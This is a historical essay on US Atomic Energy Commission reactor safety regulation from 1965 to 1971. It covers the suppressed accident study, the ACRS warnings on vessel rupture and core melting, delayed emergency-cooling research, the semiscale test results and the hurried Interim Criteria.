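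Walker argues that science lost little. The update used better computer models of how radioactivity would escape and spread, but its main lesson was the obvious one that a large reactor can do more harm than a small one if everything fails. On his account, the benefits of publication seemed small compared with the disadvantage of giving critics an issue they would surely exploit. This seems right about Brookhaven's half of the work but less convincing about the probabilities. The 1-in-500 limit showed how little the operating record could prove about safety, which was useful for the public to know when the AEC was describing a catastrophe as highly improbable and considering reactors in cities. Outside review might also have helped with the quarrel between Brookhaven and Oak Ridge over how much radioactivity would escape, but the only outsiders the AEC consulted were from the industry.

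The word "suppressed" is easiest to justify for what happened after the commissioners had made up their minds. An agency may reasonably decline to finish a weak study, and the letter to Holifield was accurate but incomplete. Ramey's call to the editors and Palfrey's last reply to Pesonen, however, were meant to keep people from learning that there was anything to ask for. Palfrey had warned in March how this would look, but by October he was signing the denials himself. Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". He also thinks the secrecy was a mistake even by the AEC's own standards. It gave opponents an emotional issue, and it meant that the AEC would have to explain both the figures and the concealment if the drafts ever came out, as they did in 1973.

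## Warnings from the safety advisers, 1965–1968

The Brookhaven scientists had assumed a hole in the containment without always explaining how an accident would make one. By August 1966 the ACRS was worried about two ways it could happen. The steel vessel around the core might burst, or the core might melt through the floor. The committee wrote the AEC a letter about each danger. The commissioners published the letter about vessels with a statement of their own and asked the committee to hold back the one about melting.

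### The pressure vessel letter

In the mid-1960s the steel walls of a reactor's pressure vessel were three to ten inches thick. If the vessel split, the core would lose its water, and the break might disable the emergency systems and send pieces of steel through the containment. Designers did not plan for this because they considered it "incredible", the industry's word for an accident too unlikely to design against.

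Their confidence rested on the good record of large industrial vessels built to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers code. Rogers McCullough, who had signed the ACRS's Fermi letter in 1956, questioned this in April 1965, pointing out that the owners of ordinary vessels regularly inspected them and repaired flaws, which nobody was doing with reactor vessels. Research on how radiation changed the steel had also only recently begun. The ACRS had asked in a November 1963 letter for work on the probability of a gross rupture.

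The issue became urgent when Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second reactor at Dresden, about forty miles from Chicago. At 715 MW (electrical), it would be much larger than any plant the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne and a member of the ACRS, asked the manufacturer, General Electric, what would happen if the vessel ruptured. A company representative answered that the containment could withstand a partial break but not "a complete break". Committee members disagreed about whether a complete break was possible. They approved the plant because the site was rural, and wrote separately to the AEC so that nobody would treat the approval as a precedent for cities.

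The ACRS's *Reactor Pressure Vessels*, a two-page letter signed by the committee's chairman, W. D. Manly, on 24 November 1965, is mild in tone. The committee agreed with the industry that a vessel failure leading to a breach of containment was very improbable, and it saw no undue hazard to the public. It recommended better stress analysis, and better inspection in the factory and during the vessel's working life. It also asked for ways to limit the harm if a vessel did burst, such as a containment that flying pieces could not penetrate and core cooling that would still work after the vessel had moved or split. It said such designs would become "desirable, even prudent" as reactors grew larger, more numerous and closer to cities.

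For the first time, the AEC attached its own statement to an ACRS letter, promising an "augmented and accelerated" research programme and saying it would continue to judge reactors case by case. According to Walker, industry representatives were openly hostile. "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine," one complained. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, believed that the possibility of a massive failure "has been reduced to zero". The complaint about proof has some force, since the committee could keep asking questions without paying for the answers. But a good record could not show that the risk was zero, just as 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe could not show that reactors were safe.

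The ACRS got most of what it wanted on vessel inspection. The engineering society agreed to re-examine its code, but the ACRS did not want to wait and asked the regulatory staff to impose stricter standards. The staff warned companies that it would check whether inspectors could examine a vessel for cracks after the plant had started up. It then wrote detailed criteria for designing, making, inspecting and testing vessels, a job the AEC normally left to outside experts, and published them for comment in August 1967. Experts from the Atomic Industrial Forum objected that some could not be met with "current technology". The criteria were formally only guidelines, but the AEC used them to judge applications, and the engineering society eventually adopted some of them. By July 1968 the ACRS was satisfied that vessels had become considerably more reliable.

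In this case, a warning from the AEC's own advisers led manufacturers to change their practices within about three years. It probably helped that the letter was public and that the regulatory staff agreed with it. Better inspection was also affordable and did not require the AEC to admit that any approved plant was unsafe.

The committee had less success with designs that could survive a burst vessel. At Indian Point 2, a reactor planned for the Hudson valley north of New York City, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, surrounded the vessel with concrete to contain a split. But nobody had a solution for the case where all the bolts holding down the vessel's lid failed at once. A consultant to the regulatory staff reported that the lid would then go through the top of the containment (Gaske, 1966, *Minutes of Indian Point 2 Subcommittee Meeting*). Westinghouse had earlier estimated that the lid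 could rise 500 feet or more, but considered such a failure incredible.

Okrent raised the issue again in 1968, over two reactors at Zion, Illinois. McKinley (1968) recorded in *Summary of 98th ACRS Meeting* that three members agreed that June to draft a general letter about vessel failures at populous sites. In July the committee drafted a letter to Seaborg that praised the progress on inspection but called for "substantial additional measures" in more populated areas. It never sent the letter, and Walker found no explanation. Okrent made the point in comments he added to the committee's report on Zion.

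### Why a melted core might breach the containment

Reactor experts were confident that the containment at the early, small plants would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. They became less confident as plants grew larger, because the larger plants produced more decay heat and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings to match. A building's ability to absorb heat and pressure depends partly on its volume.

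In June 1966 Westinghouse gave an ACRS subcommittee a timetable for an accident at Indian Point 2 in which a pipe broke and nothing cooled the core. The water would rush out within 12 seconds, and melting would begin at 145 seconds. The bottom of the vessel would be dry after about ten minutes, and the molten fuel would melt through it after about 38 minutes. The fuel might then melt through the concrete foundation of the containment and sink into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", because the fuel would be heading towards China. Molten fuel might also break the containment from inside, by causing a steam explosion on contact with water or by releasing gases that could explode.

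Until about 1966, experts treated a melted core and a failed containment as independent events. Jordan (1983), reviewing Okrent's history of reactor regulation, reports that Okrent searched old papers for the moment when they realised that a melted core would cause the containment to fail. He found that they still assumed independence in minutes from November 1965 but were discussing the connection by June 1966.

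The difference greatly affects the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a core has a one-in-a-thousand chance of melting and a containment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The chance of both is one in a million if the two are independent, but one in a thousand if a melted core always breaches the containment. Nobody knew the real numbers, or whether a breach was certain. But once the containment could no longer be trusted to hold a melted core, the public's safety depended mainly on emergency cooling.

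The regulatory staff had not yet taken this into account. At the June meeting one of its members, R. S. Boyd, acknowledged that the staff's position was inconsistent. The staff assumed that the core melted when it calculated how much radioactivity would escape from the fuel, but not when it considered what a molten mass might do to the building.

### The letter that the committee did not send

In the summer of 1966 the ACRS was reviewing Indian Point 2 and a third reactor at Dresden. Dresden III was to be a copy of the plant the committee had approved the year before, and committee member Theos Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had expected "a very easy time" with it. But neither manufacturer could show how to deal with a melted core. General Electric relied on emergency cooling and agreed to add another system for flooding the core. Westinghouse argued, without experimental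 evidence, that water around the outside of the vessel would keep the molten fuel inside. As a backup it proposed a "core catcher", a water-cooled steel tank under the vessel.

The applicants discussed these problems with the committee in private. Earlier that June the regulatory staff had told both utilities that neither it nor the ACRS was asking for written information about core melting or the reliability of emergency cooling. Gaske recorded no reason. Written answers in an application would normally have gone into the AEC's Public Document Room.

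The ACRS again chose to approve the plants and write separately about the general problem. Its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (16 August 1966) asked for more flow capacity in the emergency cooling systems. It repeated the utility's claim that melted fuel would stay in the reactor vessel, but did not mention that a melted core might breach the containment.

Okrent, by then the committee's chairman, drafted the separate letter with Harry Monson of Argonne and Nunzio Palladino of Pennsylvania State University. They conceded that a meltdown combined with a failure of emergency cooling was unlikely, but urged the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find designs that could withstand a melted core if the cooling failed. They wanted this work to reach "a high state of development" within two years. They considered existing designs adequate for remote sites but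 thought the public needed "still greater protection" near reactors closer to cities.

The AEC had complained in 1965 that the vessel letter came without warning. This time the committee showed its draft to Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff, who passed it to the commissioners. They met the committee on 8 September and asked it to withhold the letter. They said that the problems were not urgent and that the AEC was already paying for research on them. They also feared that the letter "might lead to misunderstanding by the public" while some people were opposing Indian Point 2. Seaborg thought the letter could harm the industry and wanted more study before anyone made the problems public. He offered to set up a task force on core melting and emergency cooling, and asked the committee to wait for its report.

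Some members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go to the AEC. The committee gave way after a long discussion. Members thought the task force was a good idea and hoped they had already made their point with the draft. They also worried that acting hastily would help critics who called the committee capricious or hostile to reactors.

The ACRS itself wanted its deliberations kept private. In *PL-89-487, Amending Section 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act* (ACRS, 1966), a letter about the new public information law, Okrent had told Seaborg on 3 August that disclosing the committee's discussions and drafts "would hurt rather than help the cause of public safety". The AEC had to publish the committee's reports, but not general letters such as the one on melting. The members who protested in September seem to have wanted to commit the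 AEC and the industry to action more than to inform the public.

Part of the draft survived in the ACRS's *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), which Okrent sent to Seaborg on 12 October. It listed research on molten fuel as the first priority and emergency cooling as the second. The committee also asked the industry to develop designs that could cope with a failure of emergency cooling. But the letter did not mention the containment, set a two-year target or call for greater protection near cities.

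The delay had a more immediate effect on the people near Indian Point. A licensing board held the public hearing on the plant on 14 and 15 September, six days after the commissioners' request, and the AEC issued the construction permit on 14 October, according to the AEC's account. Elizabeth Hogan, a New Yorker who spoke at the hearing about the possibility of an accident, later complained to the Joint Committee that the board had refused to let her group, the Conservation Center, raise its questions. Conway (1967), the Joint Committee's executive director, forwarded her letter to Seaborg. Hogan noted that the board had seen in the ACRS's requests about emergency cooling "a concern not heretofore expressed", which the unsent letter would have explained.

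Hogan asked, among other things, how the authorities would warn and evacuate the public in a major accident. In June the utility, Consolidated Edison, had told the ACRS subcommittee that it had not tested its emergency procedures for such an accident because doing so might be bad for public relations.

### Why the regulatory staff was less worried

Price's staff had approved both plants with few reservations. They accepted the ACRS's questions about melting as legitimate, but thought emergency cooling was very unlikely to fail after a loss of coolant. They thought improving the cooling made more sense than designing for its failure. Both plants were also on sites that already had reactors and met the AEC's guidelines.

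The ACRS wanted extra protection mainly for reactors nearer to cities, where the staff did not intend to allow any for the foreseeable future. Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, said in August 1966 that urban reactors would have to wait until experts had answered the questions about vessels and melting. The staff also held that any safety feature required in a city would have to be required at every plant, so it could not apply the committee's proposals to only a few.

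Walker thinks this disagreement about sites was the main reason the staff responded more slowly. He also describes pressure from elsewhere in the agency, where the commissioners and the reactor development division feared that costly new requirements or slow licensing would end the boom in reactor orders from utilities.

The staff did act on emergency cooling. At Okrent's suggestion, it told the owners of older plants to make it a top priority to check whether their emergency cooling was adequate. Some of these plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling. When General Electric suggested that better cooling might justify "compensating adjustments" in the equipment for limiting an accident's consequences, Beck advised the commissioners that plants still needed both the cooling and that equipment.

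Emergency cooling was still unproven, so the staff's belief that the danger was remote rested on engineering judgement, which weakened its case. Its argument about cities was also weak for Indian Point, which the ACRS described as lying in a region of "relatively high population density".

### The Ergen report

Price chose William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge and a former member of the ACRS, to chair the task force. Six of the other eleven members came from industry and five from AEC-funded national laboratories and non-profit institutions. The AEC asked for a report in about two months. Ergen told the ACRS in December 1966 that the task force's membership raised the "possibility that its final report would be too optimistic".

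The members agreed that if emergency cooling failed after a loss-of-coolant accident, the containment would probably be breached, but they disagreed about how much anyone knew about the cooling's reliability. The industry representatives were especially anxious not to cast doubt on plants that were already running or approved. Ergen and a minority thought that many of the draft's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". They considered publishing a dissent, but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revise the text.

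The AEC then asked for more changes. Seaborg said the findings would "cause some excitement", and Commissioner James Ramey worried about the effect of certain passages if people read them alone. At the regulatory staff's urging, the task force put more emphasis on careful reactor design and the low probability of severe accidents, and warned readers not to take its accident scenarios out of context. These edits made the report more reassuring but did not remove its main finding.

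In a report published in October 1967, the task force wrote that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, existing knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the containment would hold. Molten fuel seemed likely to penetrate it within a few hours to a few days. Walker calls this the first public acknowledgement from an official source that an accident could breach the containment. In this respect the report was more disturbing than Brookhaven's unpublished drafts, in which radioactivity escaped by chance, such as through an open door.

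The task force nevertheless concluded that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on existing emergency cooling. It recommended more research on the subject and stricter standards for pipes, pumps and valves, since poor design and faulty welds had already caused small leaks. The ACRS had particularly wanted designs that could withstand a melted core, but the task force proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on them.

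The AEC published the report but tried not to attract attention to it. The regulatory staff drafted several press releases, one of which summarised the findings at length. The commissioners chose the least informative, which announced that the task force had finished a study that would be "of great value to the Commission", without indicating what it had found. The AEC also withdrew the report's "WASH" number, which made copies harder to obtain. Anyone who knew about the report could still read all 226 pages in the Public Document Room, though a resident of the Hudson valley would have had little reason to look for it there. The AEC had been much more secretive about the Brookhaven study.

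The regulatory staff found the report too optimistic about emergency cooling, and told the ACRS that the existing test data "fall short" of what was needed. In February 1968 the ACRS thanked the task force for "a valuable service" but regretted that it had said so little about new designs. Milton Shaw, who headed the reactor development division, ignored requests from both bodies for a study of designs that could survive a meltdown. The ACRS noted in a later letter on research that its advice on such designs would not be followed for the time being, partly for lack of money. In June 1968 the committee gave up the core catcher at Indian Point 2, agreeing with Consolidated Edison that it was not essential. McKinley recorded an estimated cost of about $750,000.

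The task force had also paid little attention to what could go wrong before the fuel melted. It concluded that fuel would not melt below the melting point of zirconium, about 3,600°F (2,000°C), but steam could make the cladding brittle at much lower temperatures. If the cladding then shattered, the core might collapse into a shape that water could not cool. The ACRS had told Shaw in an April 1967 letter that studies of emergency cooling gave too little attention to distorted fuel. Joseph Lieberman, who ran safety research in Shaw's own division, warned colleagues in February 1968 that the margin of safety in present designs was "not large, at best".

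Emergency cooling might damage the pressure vessel. Cold water on hot steel was likely to crack it, and if a crack went through the wall, the emergency water would drain out. In June 1968 one ACRS member, Spencer Bush, told his colleagues that a test programme would need another four to five years to supply the data for a proper calculation. At Zion, the committee settled for leaving room for a system that could flood the space around the vessel, which the utility would install if the research showed that the vessel might fail.

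## Delayed research, failed cooling tests and a hurried rule, 1967–1971

By 1968 the safety of large reactors depended mainly on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor. The AEC planned to test it at the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50 MW (thermal) reactor it was building in Idaho so that engineers could deliberately drain its cooling water. When construction began in 1964, the AEC expected to run the main experiment in the winter of 1968. By early 1970 it expected the nuclear tests to begin no sooner than late 1974, while utilities went on building full-size plants.

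The AEC had withheld the Brookhaven drafts in 1965, but it had no LOFT results to withhold because the tests had been delayed. There is no sign that anyone at the AEC delayed the tests for fear of what they might show. Still, the regulatory staff had to judge emergency cooling without the evidence. When a much smaller experiment gave bad results at the end of 1970, the AEC tried to keep them quiet and then wrote a rule in a hurry.

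### Why the test reactor was late

Phillips Petroleum, an oil company that ran safety research at the AEC's Idaho testing station, began the LOFT programme in 1963 at a planned cost of $19.4 million. *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter in Idaho National Laboratory's history of itself, describes the original plan as fairly simple. Operators would break an 18-inch coolant pipe, keep all emergency water away from the core and study the melting fuel.

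In 1967 the AEC changed the aim to finding out whether emergency cooling could prevent the melting. Phillips would start with small experiments on an electrically heated core. It would then run LOFT itself for at least twenty hours, break a pipe and turn on the emergency cooling. It would repeat the test with a cooling system that delivered water more slowly than designed. Phillips hoped to finish by September 1972.

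Walker finds several reasons why it did not. The new aim required new equipment, and designing it almost stopped construction for two years. According to the Idaho history, construction stopped completely from May 1968 to October 1970. Both the regulatory staff and the reactor development division thought the redesign was essential, and it made the experiment more useful for licensing.

Milton Shaw, the division's head, blamed Phillips for much of the delay. He complained in July 1968 that the company took little interest in its safety work and had failed to recruit the engineers it needed. Phillips promised to re-examine its performance but denied that it had serious problems. In 1969 Phillips became a minority partner in the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which took over most of the work. Aerojet-General, a rocket manufacturer, was the majority owner.

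Shaw's quality rules added to the delay. He was a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had built the nuclear navy, and he had recently watched another Idaho test reactor start up late. Its builders had ruined a large coolant pipe by over-pressurising it, which delayed the reactor by a year and cost millions of dollars, and had installed the drives for its control cylinders backwards. Shaw argued that a test would be worthless if an unrelated part failed during it. He also wanted to use LOFT to develop standards for commercial plants. Phillips replied in June 1968 that LOFT was not a commercial plant and that its purpose was to have an accident. Shaw did not give way, and the standards were so strict that no manufacturer would bid to supply one of the pumps.

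Shaw had a point, since a faulty pump could have spoiled an experiment that was very expensive to repeat. But the regulators needed an answer soon, and they could have worked with a less precise one. Scientists in Idaho thought it unfair that Shaw blamed Phillips for a delay he had largely caused himself, and Idaho National Laboratory takes their side. Most of the criticism of Phillips that Walker quotes comes from Shaw and the AEC, so the contractor's failings may look worse in the files than they were.

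### The breeder and the safety budget

In 1967 the Johnson administration, short of money while paying for the Vietnam War and large social programmes, ordered agencies to cut their spending by 10 per cent. The Bureau of the Budget asked the AEC why safety research should keep growing when the agency was issuing "substantial numbers" of licences for reactors it had judged safe.

The question was awkward because safe plants made the research seem unnecessary, while calling the research essential suggested that the AEC was approving plants too soon. The AEC answered that it had issued construction permits, not operating licences, and that "many safety issues" remained before it could let a substantial number of the plants run. The bureau refused the large increases that the AEC wanted in the safety budget but did not insist on cuts.

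Shaw had to divide what was left between light-water reactors, which utilities were buying, and fast breeders, the type built at the Fermi plant. The commissioners and the Joint Committee were more interested in breeders because they promised an almost unlimited supply of fuel. Seaborg called their development "a priority national goal", and Holifield complained that it was going too slowly. The AEC spent $5.2 million on the breeders' own safety problems in the 1969 financial year and $7 million in 1970. Spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971.

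According to Walker, Shaw knew that important questions about light-water reactors were still open when he cut research on them to pay for work on the breeder. The commissioners supported his choice. Walker doubts that even strong protests from the regulatory staff would have changed it.

In Walker's account, LOFT's allocation rose gradually while inflation and the quality rules pushed up its costs. This does not quite support the belief of some people in Idaho that Shaw was taking LOFT's money for the breeder. The cuts did more obvious damage to the smaller light-water experiments, some of which the AEC suspended or ended. The Idaho Nuclear Corporation laid off researchers. According to Idaho National Laboratory, officials also held back some funds that Congress had appropriated. When Robert Gillette investigated the programme for *Science* in 1972, nationally known scientists met him secretly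 at night on a back street in Idaho Falls.

The manufacturers did not want to make up the shortfall. They told the regulatory staff and the ACRS in February 1968 that they had enough information for their current designs. They also seemed to think that the AEC should pay to answer these questions because the AEC and the ACRS had raised them. LOFT was meant to simulate a large pipe breaking completely and instantly. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, objected that "things don't break that way". By November 1969 an industry representative was complaining that LOFT was "soaking up money and manpower".

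The ACRS took the opposite view. Its executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, wrote in March 1967 that it was hard to say "just how much margin, if any" the safety systems had. The committee wanted a larger programme, though its members disagreed about whether they could learn much from a reactor as small as LOFT about plants some sixty times as powerful.

Harold Price's regulatory staff wanted the research results but did not think permits should be held up to wait for them. Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, remarked that the AEC had never "been able to answer all safety questions". This position was practical, but it left the staff with little influence over the research. The reactor development division sometimes did not tell the staff what a project would cost or when it would finish. Because the plants got their permits anyway, the division faced few consequences for being late.

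### The semiscale tests

Engineers had to use computer programs, which the industry called codes, to predict what would happen if a pipe broke at a commercial plant. Charles Leeper, who managed the Idaho work for Aerojet, described the task in Physics Today in 1973 as predicting the course of an accident without having to "incapacitate a full-size reactor". The small semiscale tests in Idaho were a way to check the codes before LOFT was ready.

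In November and December 1970, the Idaho Nuclear Corporation ran four tests of emergency cooling on a crude model of a pressurised-water reactor. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant, and electricity, rather than decay heat, warmed it. The researchers heated the core, opened a break in the piping and let the hot water rush out as steam, a stage called the blowdown. Then they injected the emergency cooling water.

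Almost none of the emergency water cooled the core. Walker reports that high steam pressure in the vessel blocked the water's path, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break. In February 1971 the company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

The apparatus differed from a real reactor in ways that probably made this result more likely. It had only one coolant loop, which contained the break. A commercial plant had two to four loops, so emergency water could still reach the core through the unbroken ones. The channels that directed the water were also very different. Because of these differences, nobody could apply the 90 per cent figure to a power station.

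*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter about the scientists who later took up the issue, argues that the tests cast more doubt on the codes than on any particular plant. The researchers had not expected the water to miss the core, and the manufacturers relied on similar calculations to show that their emergency cooling would work. A test model can show that a method of prediction is unreliable even if it does not resemble a power plant. One of the scientists who worked on the tests felt "pretty sure" that emergency water would flood a real core, but said that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

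George Brockett of the Idaho Nuclear Corporation told an ACRS subcommittee in May 1971 that, after the blowdown, only about 16 feet of water would be available to push the emergency water up through the core. A column of that height exerts about 7 pounds per square inch, about half of atmospheric pressure. Water touching hot fuel turns to steam, and if the steam could not escape easily, a fairly small build-up of pressure would stop the water from rising, a problem engineers called steam binding. Possible remedies included spraying water onto the top of the core or injecting it directly among the fuel rods, but American pressurised-water plants did not have such systems.

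### Swollen and brittle cladding

Water reaching the core would not cool it adequately if the fuel had already lost its shape. Early in 1971, scientists at Oak Ridge reported on experiments in which they heated fuel rods to the temperatures expected in a loss-of-coolant accident. The gas inside a hot rod makes the cladding swell, which narrows the channels between the rods. Industry tests had suggested that the swelling would not exceed 60 per cent, but the Oak Ridge scientists found that it might exceed 100 per cent.

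The manufacturers claimed that the cladding would not fail below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). But the Oak Ridge scientists found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,370°C), and after thirty-five minutes at only 1,950°F (1,070°C). The danger therefore depended on time as well as temperature. Emergency cooling that worked within a few minutes would probably prevent it, but the semiscale tests had just raised the possibility that the water would arrive late.

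The two sets of results made each other more worrying. Neither proved that emergency cooling would fail in a real accident.

### Keeping the results inside the agency

Price told the ACRS in March 1971 that his staff doubted it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the emergency cooling was adequate at several plants awaiting a permit or licence. He had set up a task force under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer and former ACRS chairman. Price asked the task force for a paper on emergency cooling within a month, and wanted no public discussion of the semiscale tests until he had the paper.

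Hanauer soon learned the effects of the budget cuts from Andrew Pressesky, who was in charge of nuclear safety in Shaw's division. Pressesky told him that the contractor had dismantled the semiscale apparatus to build a better one and that there was "no money to put [it] back together". Eight of the twelve researchers working in support of LOFT would lose their jobs within months unless the AEC found more money. When Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?", Pressesky told him about the cladding.

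The results came at a bad time for the AEC. The Joint Committee was criticising it for slow licensing and planned to hold hearings on the subject. Parts of the country were short of electricity. Five plants were ready for a licensing decision, and dozens more were to follow. Citizens' groups, which could join licensing hearings as parties (intervenors), were already arguing that emergency cooling might not work, and the test results would have strengthened their case.

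Walker writes that the AEC went to "extraordinary lengths" to keep its review internal, and did not even tell the Joint Committee. Scientists had been hearing rumours since a meeting in mid-February, where a researcher described the cuts to LOFT's supporting work and appealed to industry for money. Then two Joint Committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg quickly wrote to the committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore, in early May. He said emergency cooling margins "may not be as large as those predicted previously", and that some licences would be late.

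After the committee released Seaborg's letter, intervenors and companies in the industry demanded the details. One company official asked how they could explain the problem to customers when the AEC had said nothing. On 26 May the *Washington Post* reported the semiscale tests on its front page. The AEC responded with a press release the next day, more than three months after its contractor had reported the results. The release stressed that a loss-of-coolant accident was very unlikely and, correctly, that the tests did not accurately represent a real reactor.

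A short period of private study would have been defensible, since the tests were crude and Price had asked for an answer in a month. The AEC's silence towards the Joint Committee is harder to defend, because the agency had a legal duty to keep the committee informed. The committee was pressing the AEC to license plants faster without knowing that the agency's own reviewers had doubts about them.

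Some critics called for the AEC to stop issuing licences and close the eleven plants already operating. Edward David, President Nixon's science adviser, told Seaborg that the case raised a question about the "adequacy and effectiveness" of the AEC's safety research. Walker observes that people had reversed the Budget Bureau's old question and now asked why the AEC was granting licences before finishing the research.

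### The day after the story

On 27 May, the day of the press release, an ACRS subcommittee met at Chicago's O'Hare airport to discuss safety research with officials from the regulatory staff and Shaw's division. The minutes, *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (ACRS, 1971), help explain why the evidence was missing.

A joint steering committee was supposed to coordinate the division's research with the regulators' needs, but Pressesky said it had not met for a year. He said his division did not feel obliged to maintain a research programme that was "sufficient" for the country's needs. When a regulatory official pointed out that the staff had given the division considerable guidance, Pressesky agreed, but said nobody had highlighted emergency cooling as needing research until the semiscale tests. The ACRS had ranked it second among its research priorities in October 1966. Asked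 whether finding problems was part of his division's job, Pressesky replied that it was helpful if industry had already identified a problem when the division asked for money.

Someone at the meeting pointed out that researchers free to follow their own interests, not an industry-sponsored programme, had discovered that cladding could become brittle. David Okrent of the ACRS concluded that some safety research should be free from industrial direction. At the time, the division was trying to arrange for industry to pay for part of the safety research.

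Morris Rosen, a member of the regulatory staff, was the most pessimistic about the codes. He said they could not predict what would happen after a large break in one of the pipes carrying cooled water back to the reactor, and that several people who knew the codes well thought the results could not be believed. He did not expect a solution within a year. Yet he considered it an acceptable risk to keep existing reactors running until LOFT produced results, and was more worried about the turmoil if those results forced design changes. Hanauer suggested that one way to get manufacturers to deal with the problem was to stop issuing licences.

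The AEC did look for more money. Seaborg telephoned the budget office to ask it to restore funds for research "on a crash basis", and got an extra $2 million. George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, told the Joint Committee that the AEC needed $30 million or $40 million more.

The AEC cancelled its funding for the Oak Ridge experiments on fuel rods in June 1971, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*. These experiments were among the most relevant to the rule the AEC was about to write. William Cottrell, who ran nuclear safety research at the laboratory, wrote that his group was "astounded" and that nobody really knew what would happen in a core that had lost its coolant. The cancellation may have been an ordinary budget cut that was already under way.

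### What the Interim Criteria required

In early June the commissioners decided not to wait for Hanauer's task force or for new tests. On 19 June they announced the Interim Criteria, standards for judging emergency cooling. The AEC published them in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal of regulations, on 29 June, the date cited in later rules and court opinions. The criteria took effect at once, without the usual period for public comment.

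Under the Interim Criteria, a company had to calculate what would happen if its plant lost its coolant and show that four conditions held:

- The cladding would get no hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C).
- No more than 1 per cent of the cladding would react with water or steam. This limited the heat and hydrogen that the reaction produced.
- The core would keep a shape that water could cool, and the water would cool the cladding before it became brittle.
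- The system would go on removing decay heat for as long as necessary.

The companies also had to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost. This assumption came directly from the semiscale tests and meant counting a quarter to a third of the supply as lost. The rest would enter the vessel once the pressure had fallen. Other assumptions were also pessimistic, such as a complete break in the largest pipe.

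If the calculated temperature was too high, the simplest remedy was to run the reactor at lower power, so that the fuel held less heat when the accident began. The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* reported that this prospect had "sent a shock wave through the industry". The expected reductions were only 7 or 8 per cent for two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 per cent for Indian Point 2, and no plant had to close. Shaw thought the criteria too strict, but the manufacturers did not consider them unreasonable. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* calls them "remarkably convenient for the nuclear industry" because every plant in operation or up for licensing could meet them, which overstates the case given the power reductions.

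The AEC treated the oldest plants most leniently. In a July 1971 letter, it gave Pacific Gas and Electric until January 1972 to analyse the cooling at its Humboldt Bay reactor in California, and until July 1974 to make any improvements needed to meet the criteria. In the meantime, the company was to inspect its pipes more thoroughly and improve its leak detection. The AEC prepared similar letters for six other plants. An internal slip attached to the letters said of the emergency cooling at these plants only that "some may meet the interim acceptance criteria". The AEC was prepared to let reactors run for up to three years with emergency cooling that might not meet its new criteria.

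The temperature limit was the most disputed number. The table compares it with the evidence available at the time.

| Source of the figure | Cladding temperature | Time at that temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers: no failure below this | 2,700°F | Not specified |
| Oak Ridge: significant embrittlement | 2,500°F | 2 minutes |
| Interim Criteria: highest temperature allowed | 2,300°F | No fixed limit |
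| Oak Ridge: significant embrittlement | 1,950°F | 35 minutes |

The Interim Criteria's limit of 2,300°F was well below the manufacturers' figure, and a core cooled quickly by emergency water would probably have stayed intact. But the AEC set no time limit, although Oak Ridge had shown that time mattered. The criteria required companies to cool the cladding before it became brittle but did not define when that was. Cottrell told the AEC that his staff doubted whether 2,300°F would prevent embrittlement under all conditions. He was not an alarmist, and in 1964 had complained that Brookhaven's accident study was too pessimistic. When the AEC replaced the Interim Criteria, it lowered the limit to 2,200°F and added a separate limit on how much of the cladding could oxidise, as the Federal Register recorded in January 1974.

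### Why the AEC did not wait

Hanauer's task force had found that a month was not long enough. Most of its members thought the work so far generally confirmed that the cooling systems had a margin of safety. Others argued that the codes were unproven and unreliable on important points, and that only more experiments could settle the matter. The commissioners used the group's preliminary findings without waiting for it to resolve the disagreement.

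The AEC had several reasons to hurry. The Joint Committee's hearings on licensing opened on 22 June, three days after the announcement. The AEC drew its licensing boards, the three-member panels that heard individual cases, from a pool of 29 people, who were due to meet later that month. Seaborg said that the AEC had "an immediate problem to solve with respect to the attitudes of licensing boards". More than fifty applications were under review. President Nixon had also made the breeder reactor the centrepiece of his energy message on 4 June, partly to win Holifield's support for a reorganisation of the government. Nixon's staff became concerned when CBS News reported the message alongside complaints about the semiscale tests.

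The ACRS had very little time to comment, and advised the commissioners on 17 June on a draft dated the same day. In a letter the following January, *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (ACRS, 1972), the committee recalled telling them that the draft was satisfactory but "an interim solution only". It had also asked for more experiments and for a public statement that work on new or heavily modified cooling systems must continue. By January it said that some provisions were clearly cautious while others "may not be conservative", though it still thought the criteria as a whole were adequate for temporary use. It also recommended that new plants have better emergency cooling even if existing designs met the criteria.

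Walker concludes that the AEC rushed the criteria mainly for political reasons, since it could have waited for more data if its main concern had been technical. The deadlines make his explanation of the timing convincing. But LOFT was years away, and without new criteria the regulatory staff would have had to stop licensing plants or keep approving them by methods it no longer trusted. A strict temporary rule was a sensible solution, and this one was stricter than what it replaced. The staff also had reasons for confidence, because emergency cooling systems had improved a good deal since 1966 and several other experiments had matched predictions.

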